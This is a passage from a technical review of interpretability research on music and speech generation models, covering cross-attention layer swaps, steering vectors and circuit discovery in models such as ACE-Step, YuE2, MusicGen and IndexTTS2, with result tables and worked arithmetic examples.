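Cross-attention turns the prompt into keys and values, which determine how much attention each word receives and what the model copies from it. Staniszewski and colleagues generated audio from a prompt such as one with a female singer and saved the keys and values. Then they ran the same prompt with a male singer, inserted the saved keys and values at one layer, and measured how far the audio moved towards the female version:

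impact = (one layer swapped − none swapped) / (all layers swapped − none swapped)

Each term is the similarity between the audio and the concept's name. If the similarity is 0.10 with no swap, 0.22 with one layer swapped and 0.30 with all layers swapped, that one layer's impact is (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 60%.

The experiments covered singer's gender, tempo, mood, instruments and genres, with up to 256 prompts per concept and eight seeds for each. In each model, the same few layers mattered for nearly every concept. These were layers 6 and 7 of 24 in ACE-Step, layers 11 and 12 of 24 in Stable Audio Open, and four of the 64 layers in AudioLDM2.

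The keys and values depend only on the prompt, so this swap has the same effect as giving one layer a different prompt. The experiment therefore shows where a concept in the text enters the audio, but other layers may do most of the computation that turns the concept into sound.

The steering vectors were differences in mean activations between paired prompts such as "a happy song" and "a sad song". They were added to the cross-attention outputs of ACE-Step, and each output vector was then rescaled to its original length. The table shows the change in CLAP score between the strongest steering in each direction, with the FAD from the unsteered music in brackets.

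| Concept | All 24 layers | The 22 others | Layers 6 and 7 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 0.106 (0.486) | −0.011 (0.467) | 0.100 (0.276) |
| Singer's gender | 0.244 (1.148) | 0.145 (1.406) | 0.174 (0.309) |
| Tempo | 0.164 (0.858) | 0.036 (0.426) | 0.143 (0.533) |
| Mood | 0.162 (1.155) | 0.046 (0.683) | 0.136 (0.406) |

Steering only layers 6 and 7 produced 71–94% of the effect of steering all 24. The middle column is a strong control, because steering the other 22 layers produced a smaller effect for every concept. But for the singer's gender, those 22 layers still produced more than half of the full effect, so the claim that control collapses without layers 6 and 7 is too strong for that concept.

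### Is diffusion easier to steer?

Steering may work better in a diffusion model because the model revises the whole clip at every pass. ACE-Step refined all 30 seconds over 60 passes in these tests, so a later pass can repair a flaw from an earlier one. MusicGen can't change a token once it has generated it, so if an edit causes a harsh sound at step 100, the remaining 1,400 steps continue from that sound.

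Even a weak edit soon makes MusicGen's piece diverge from the unedited version, as shown earlier. If a diffusion model starts from the same noise and adds no more during sampling, its output should change gradually as the edit gets stronger. This makes it easier to slow a song down without turning it into a different song.

Diffusion also has feedback, because each edited draft is the input to the next pass. Steering all of ACE-Step's layers moved the music much further from the original than steering two layers. Feedback can also help an autoregressive model, because once drums have started, they often continue without further edits.

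None of these studies compares the two kinds of model directly, and their results can't be compared with each other because they use different prompts, judges and reference sets for FAD. Staniszewski and colleagues also searched for the best layers and rescaled the activations, so their results may be due as much to these steps as to diffusion. Verdini and colleagues rescaled the activations in their speech generators too, but addition still failed at high strength, so rescaling alone is not enough.

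A fair comparison would steer MusicGen and ACE-Step towards the same concepts from the same prompts, adjust the strengths until listeners heard equal changes, and then measure how much else changed. The comparison could also be made within a speech system that combines both designs. *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) extracts emotion directions from both the language model and the flow-matching stage of such systems, so a test could keep the words, voice and emotion the same and vary only which stage is steered.

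### What a successful edit proves

If adding a direction makes the music sound like a piano, later layers can turn that direction into piano sound, but the model may normally represent piano in another form. Suppose MusicGen's later layers compute a piano score of h₁ + h₂, and a prompt for piano music raises h₁ from 0 to 3 and leaves h₂ at 0. Adding 3 to h₂ during a guitar prompt raises the score by the same amount, so the edit succeeds even though MusicGen never uses h₂ for this purpose.

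An analyst can distinguish the two cases by removing the direction. During an ordinary piano prompt, setting h₁ to 0 removes the piano, while setting h₂ to 0 changes nothing. For a real direction, the analyst would clamp its component to the average for other instruments and listen for whether the piano disappears. If the piano remained, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model may encode the same information along several directions.

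The concern is greatest when an edit differs a lot from anything that happens in normal generation. Facchiano and colleagues took their direction from the end of the text prompt but added it at the positions where the model generates sound. They added it at every layer, so by the last layer the total change was many times the natural difference between fast and slow prompts. Verdini and colleagues stayed closer to normal activations, because their directions came from speech tokens and practical changes in rate needed strengths of less than twice the natural difference. Replacing activations with averages, as in the interchange experiment, also uses values of a natural size, but it can combine a piano average with a guitar piece in ways that never occur in normal generation.

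The studies' controls rule out different alternatives:

| Study | Compared with | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Vélez Vásquez and colleagues | No edit; swaps between instruments and genres | One sound classifier |
| Koo and colleagues | No edit; a text prompt; constant steering | Their own probes, four outside classifiers, listeners |
| Facchiano and colleagues | No edit; the opposite direction | Beat tracker, spectral centroid, FAD |
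| Joe and colleagues | A text prompt | CLAP, 24 listeners |
| *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* | No edit; a text prompt; equal steering of all layers | Probes, pitch and chord detectors, 12 listeners |
| Verdini and colleagues | No edit; time-stretching; a direction from natural speech | Speaking rate, transcription errors, voice similarity, 36 listeners |
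| Staniszewski and colleagues | No edit; steering every layer except the key ones | CLAP, a similar model called MuQ, quality scores |

None of the main comparisons includes a random direction of the same size, the control that Singh and colleagues and Yu and colleagues used on MusicGen and YuE2. This control matters least when the change is specific and reversible, since a random direction is very unlikely to raise the tempo by 40 beats per minute with one sign and lower it by almost 50 with the other. It matters more for genre, because a distorted recording can be mistaken for rock, and for removing an instrument, because almost any damage to the audio can have that effect.

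## Tracing circuits while a piece is being generated

Adding a direction can make a model's music sound like funk without showing which heads and neurons the model normally uses to produce funk. Researchers use circuit analysis to find these components. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the model's computation that is sufficient to produce a particular behaviour. The circuit's nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs. An edge links two components if one's output contributes to the other's input.

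### From a behaviour to a few heads

The standard example is the sentence about John and Mary from the section on SVD, which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a way to find the circuit in two steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one. Copy the residual stream from the first run into the second, one layer and one position at a time, and measure how much of the original prediction returns.
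2. At the last position, copy the output of one attention head at a time.

Two heads in layer 9 and one in layer 10 restored most of the prediction, and another head in layer 10 worked against it. Earlier researchers had found the same heads. The search took about seven minutes on a CPU.

The second step is this easy because the name comes next, so the analyst knows to look at the last position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, applied similar ideas to the emotion of a whole written reply, but they also measured only at the last token. Zeroing two to four neurons per layer there removed most of the emotion signal that they could remove this way. Editing the circuit produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of test cases, compared with 91.22% for adding an emotion direction.

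### A property without a position

A song is funk because of its rhythm, bass line, key and instruments, which a model determines over hundreds or thousands of steps. An analyst who examines one step may find the components that set the key and miss those that shape the rhythm. Averaging over all steps can hide components that are active at only a few. A head that contributes 1 at ten steps and nothing at the other 990 averages 0.01, so it ranks below a head that contributes 0.05 at every step.

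*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing methods for text treat a component as equally relevant at every position. It proposes marking the parts of each example that play the same role, so that they can be compared even when the examples differ in length. An analyst could do this for a score in ABC notation, which has a key, a metre and bars. Codec tokens have no such markers, so the analyst would first have to mark the beats or sections.

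### How style changes position in a YuE2 score

Yu and colleagues looked for the components behind five styles in YuE2: pop, metal, funk, blues and country. They used 54 sets of lyrics to find the components and 15 to test them. As described earlier, switching the style tag on and off at each stage placed about three quarters of its effect in score planning. A simpler test supports this result. With no tag in the later stages, using a score written with the tag rather than without it raised the CLAP hits for the four styles other than pop from 6 to 115 out of 216. The gain was uneven, with 39 hits out of 54 for country but only 9 for funk.

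They then extracted style directions at five positions, after 0, 32, 64, 128 and 256 generated tokens. At each position, they averaged the activations for the five versions of the same lyrics and subtracted that average from each version's activation, which removes most of what comes from the words. They then averaged the remainders for each style over all lyrics to get that style's direction.

A simple classifier predicted the style at almost every position, with above-chance accuracy in 79 of 80 tests. But a classifier trained at the start of the score was only 21.5% accurate at step 256, where guessing gives 20%. The directions and the neurons that write along them had changed. The table below gives the cosine between directions (0 means perpendicular) and the overlap between the selected neurons, measured as in network dissection. Chance overlap in the score is 0.005.

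| Positions compared (last layer) | Score: cosine | Score: neuron overlap | Music tokens: cosine | Music tokens: neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and any later position | about 0 | 0.005–0.009 | close to 0 | 0.024–0.026 |
| Steps 32 and 64 | 0.08 | 0.030 | 0.72 | 0.241 |
| Steps 128 and 256 | 0.57 | 0.120 | 0.72 | 0.240 |

Noise can't explain the low overlap in the score, because repeating the neuron selection at the start gave overlaps of 0.80 to 0.89. Yu and colleagues conclude that the representation of style changes as the model writes.

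The music tokens are much more consistent after the first position, possibly because they all have roughly the same function. In a score, one step may choose a key and another a note or a bar line, and style affects each choice differently. If this explanation is right, some of the change in the score comes from ABC notation and may not occur in a model like MusicGen.

### One direction from many positions

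To combine the positions, Yu and colleagues weighted each one by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the style tag. By the chain rule explained earlier, these divergences add up to the tag's effect on the whole score. Suppose a score has three steps and the analyst tracks two components:

| Step | KL divergence | Change in the two components |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed header text | 0 | (0, 2) |
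| Key | 0.9 | (3, 0) |
| First note | 0.1 | (1, 1) |

An equal average of the changes is (1.33, 1). The weighted average is 0.9 × (3, 0) + 0.1 × (1, 1) = (2.8, 0.1), which mostly reflects the choice of key. The difference matters in practice because, in a sample of six lyrics, nearly half of the first 128 steps were header text that the style hardly affects.

The same weighting gives a direction u in the residual stream. A neuron's score is then

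score = δ × (w · u)

where δ is the neuron's weighted change and w is the vector it writes to the stream. If δ is 0.5 and w · u is 0.4, the score is 0.2. Heads get a similar score. For each style, Yu and colleagues kept the 392 neurons and 168 heads with the highest scores, 560 components in all, and selected another 560 for the music-token stage. During score planning they add half of each component's δ at every step.

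The circuit contains 0.23% of the model's neurons but 37.5% of its heads (168 of 448, across 28 layers). Yu and colleagues did not trace how these components affect one another, so their circuit is a list of nodes without edges. Their scoring also favours components that write the style directly. Disturbing whole blocks had the largest effect on the final style signal in layers 3 to 12, yet about a quarter of the selected neurons were in the last layer.

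Still, setting the selected neurons to zero while the style tag was present changed the next-token probabilities about 80% as much as removing the tag did. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

The edit adds one fixed direction throughout the score, even though the style direction changes. It may work because that direction suits the few steps where the tag matters most and does little harm elsewhere. Applying the edit only at those steps would test this.

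### What the weighting and the selection contribute

All the conditions below except the prompt leave out the style text.

| Condition | CLAP hits out of 150 | Gemini hits out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30 | 30 |
| Random circuit | 34 | 33 |
| Circuit from the first score position | 73 | 84 |
| Circuit from an equal average of 128 steps | 90 | 79 |
| Style prompt | 113 | 111 |
| Ordinary steering (difference in means) | 118 | 120 |
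| KL-weighted circuit | 133 | 126 |

The circuit's lead over ordinary steering comes from producing fewer truncated songs, which count as misses. The circuit led to 4 and ordinary steering to 23. Among complete songs, the two hit the target at similar rates, 133 of 146 (91%) for the circuit and 118 of 127 (93%) for ordinary steering.

A smaller test with 70 songs separates the effect of the weighting from that of the choice of components. Yu and colleagues added the KL-weighted direction to the residual stream without a circuit. Scored with CLAP, this produced 60 hits, compared with 65 for the circuit and 52 for ordinary steering, and only one song was truncated. By this measure, most of the improvement over ordinary steering comes from the weighting. The Gemini scores don't support that conclusion, because the weighted direction got 50 hits, fewer than both ordinary steering (54) and the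 circuit (58).

The circuit also doesn't reproduce everything the prompt does. With the prompt, 93% of metal songs were in D sharp minor, while with the circuit, half were in C sharp minor. Blues songs were often in 6/8 with the prompt but never with the circuit. The two methods matched more closely on instruments, changing CLAP scores for 13 of them in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.98.

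In the preliminary test described earlier, the eleven listeners also rated how well each clip fitted the style. For styles other than pop, the average ratings were 3.79 out of 5 for the prompt, 3.63 for the circuit and 1.70 for unedited songs.

### The last chord of a phrase

Yu and Xia avoided the problem of position by choosing a musical task with a definite next token. They gave two models, ChatMusician and MuPT, 963 folk tune excerpts in ABC notation, each of which stopped just before the name of its final chord. In A major, for example, the chords before that point might be A, B minor and E, and the model should write A, the home chord.

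Their method first measures how much each earlier token contributes to a later one through attention. The size of an activation is the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, and a token's contribution is how much that size falls when the token's part is removed. Suppose an activation of (3, −1) consists of (2, 0) from a chord token, (0, −1) from a bar line and (1, 0) from the position itself. Its size is 4. Removing the chord token's part leaves (1, −1), which reduces the size by 2, while removing either of the other parts reduces it by 1. The chord token's share is therefore 50%, and the other two have 25% each.

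The search starts at the position that predicts the chord and selects the strongest link into it. It then adds to the remaining candidates the links that feed the new token in lower layers, selects the strongest, and repeats until it has included every token.

The resulting circuits contained 1.7% of the links between tokens in ChatMusician and 5.3% in MuPT. To test the circuits, Yu and Xia set the attention on those links to zero in every head. This made 83.2% of ChatMusician's correct predictions wrong, and 88.3% of MuPT's. Cutting the same number of randomly chosen links left the predictions almost unchanged.

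That control is weak because the method selects strong links. The circuits account for about 25% and 30% of the total contribution but a much smaller share of the links. A stricter control would cut random links with the same total contribution as the circuits.

To compare the types of link in the circuit, Yu and Xia cut equal numbers of each, about 48 per excerpt in ChatMusician, and measured the correct chord letter's lead over its closest alternative. Cutting links within a chord symbol lowered the lead by 1.36 more than random cuts did. Cutting links that didn't involve chord symbols, which made up 58% of the circuit, did no more damage than random cuts. The models therefore seem to assemble each chord from the characters in its symbol and then use the result, and much of the circuit may be unnecessary.

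Yu and Xia extracted a separate circuit for every excerpt and did not find one set of heads that all excerpts share. This may be common, since Franco (2026) found in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that circuits fall into groups depending on how the prompt is built, even in tasks like the John and Mary sentence. Yu and Xia also tested their circuits only by removing them, which shows that the links are needed but not that they are enough on their own.

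### From written scores to codec tokens

Both studies mostly analyse models writing music as text, which is their main limitation. In ABC notation, the key and the final chord have names, so an analyst can read the model's choice directly. The results show that circuit methods from language models work on such text, but they don't show whether those methods work on codec tokens.

Yu and colleagues also did some work on YuE2's music tokens. In the genre experiment they edited both stages, but it is hard to tell how much the music-token edit contributed. They write that all the circuit conditions used this edit. If that includes the random circuit, which had only 34 hits, the edit does little by itself.

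Their experiment on the singer's gender is clearer because the score was fixed and they edited only the music tokens. They used 32 sets of lyrics and two target genders. Judged by CLAP, 38 of the 64 outputs matched the target with a circuit from the first music-token position, compared with 41 with a text prompt, 32 with no edit and 31 with a random circuit. The circuit moved the CLAP score towards the target about half as far as the prompt did. This is evidence that a circuit operates on codec tokens, but the effect is small and nobody tested it with listeners.

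There appears to be no published circuit study of MusicGen. Koo and colleagues steered its individual attention heads but didn't trace how they work together.

### An emotion circuit on speech tokens

Speech research has gone further. In *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied IndexTTS2, which takes the emotion for its speech from a reference recording. They generated the same sentences in the same voice, using either a neutral reference or an angry, happy or sad one.

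There was no single token to examine, so they averaged the final layer's activations over all generated speech tokens. The average difference in these activations between emotional and neutral speech gave a direction for each emotion, and a clip's position along that direction served as its score for that emotion.

They first located where the emotion enters. Copying the first 32 positions of the emotional input into the neutral run reproduced the whole effect, but this was almost bound to happen because those positions contain the reference emotion. Just four of them accounted for roughly half to two thirds of the effect, which is more informative.

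Next, they estimated the influence of each of the 480 heads and 24 MLPs by multiplying the change in its output by the gradient of the emotion score. If an output rises by 2 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is 1. They selected 23 to 27 components per emotion using eight sentences, then tested them on other sentences. One test copied the components' emotional outputs into the neutral run, and the other copied their neutral outputs into the emotional run.

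| Emotion | Emotion score restored (selected / random components) | Emotion score removed (selected / random components) | Pitch change in semitones, circuit | Pitch change, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 81% / 28% | 78% / 24% | +2.77 | +0.74 |
| Happiness | 88% / 42% | 86% / 46% | +3.57 | +0.83 |
| Sadness | 74% / 34% | 75% / 40% | −1.01 | −0.17 |

Randomly chosen components also have a considerable effect, so many parts of the model carry some of the emotion. Thirteen components appear in all three circuits. Inserting their outputs from another emotion lowered the target emotion's score in 47 of 48 cases, so they carry different information for each emotion.

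The last two columns compare the circuit with simply adding the emotion direction. Du and colleagues adjusted the direction's strength so that it moved the emotion score at least as far as the circuit did, but adding the direction changed the pitch only 17–27% as much. An analyst who looked only at the emotion score would have considered the two edits equal. The comparison may understate how well steering works in general, because they added the direction at the last layer, whereas edits in the speaking-rate study by Verdini and colleagues worked best about halfway through the model.

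Du and colleagues used one voice and one reference recording per emotion, so the circuits may partly reflect those recordings. The only listener was a member of the team, who found the edited speech more emotional in all 24 trials.

Two other studies found relevant components in speech generators without tracing a circuit. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, looked for neurons that are active more often for one emotion than for others, and edited them. Listeners preferred the edited speech in 62% of comparisons. Edits worked best in the middle and later layers of the language model and had almost no effect in the module that produces the sound, just as acoustic rendering contributes almost nothing to style in YuE2. *Eliminating stability hallucinations in llm-based tts models via attention guidance* (2025)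 describes heads in the middle layers of CosyVoice2 whose attention moves forward through the text as the model generates speech. These heads could be a starting point for tracing a circuit that controls which word comes next.

### Circuits in speech classifiers

Classifiers are an easier target because the search can use the accuracy of a single label. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, trained masks that switch off most of the weights and connections in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 while keeping the correct answer. These are their results for identifying 15 vowels:

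| Network | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole encoder, with a trained output layer | 79.8% | 55.3% |
| Circuit | 89.2% | 85.6% |
| Circuit found in a network with random weights | 77.3% | 74.3% |

The circuits retain less than 8% of the weights. They outperform the circuits found in random networks, which Wei and colleagues take as evidence that the encoders learned them in training. But a circuit that outperforms the whole encoder can't simply describe what the encoder does. The random network's circuit also outperforms the complete wav2vec 2.0, so choosing which weights to keep must itself train the network to do much of the task. Like probes, circuit searches that involve training need an untrained network as a control, and this would include learned masks on a music generator.

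### What averages over time can hide

Many of the probes and decompositions described earlier average or pool activations over time. If a property's direction changes during a piece, the result may describe only the most common direction. Suppose a style tag changes the activations by (3, 0) at the first of 100 steps and by (0, 0.3) at the other 99. The average change is (0.03, 0.297), almost perpendicular to the change at the first step. If the first step determines the key, an analyst using the average would miss the direction that affects it.

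A probe trained on averages could still identify the style perfectly, because the style is readable in the later steps too, so its accuracy would not reveal a problem. SVD of the changes at all 100 steps would do better in this example because it weights each change by the square of its size. The first step contributes 3² = 9 and the other 99 together contribute 99 × 0.3² = 8.91, so the two directions would rank about equally. If the first change were only (1, 0), it would contribute 1 against 8.91, and SVD would rank its direction well below the other.

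An average direction can be a poor guide even when it looks representative. For the singer's gender in YuE2, the average over the first 128 music tokens had a cosine of 0.93 to 0.97 with the directions at steps 32, 64 and 128, but the circuit built from it had only 34 hits, compared with 38 for the circuit built from the first position.

Averaging can work, since Du and colleagues used an averaged score to find components that changed the sound. The reference emotion in their study stays the same for the whole utterance, which may make it better suited to averaging than a style that affects the key at one step and the rhythm at another.

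An analyst can check for this problem using saved activations, by training a probe at one position and testing it at others. With SVD, the analyst can decompose separate stretches of the piece and compare the directions. If the results agree, pooling the steps is reasonable. If they don't, the analyst can keep the positions separate or weight them by KL divergence, which requires only two teacher-forced runs and doesn't require naming the tokens.
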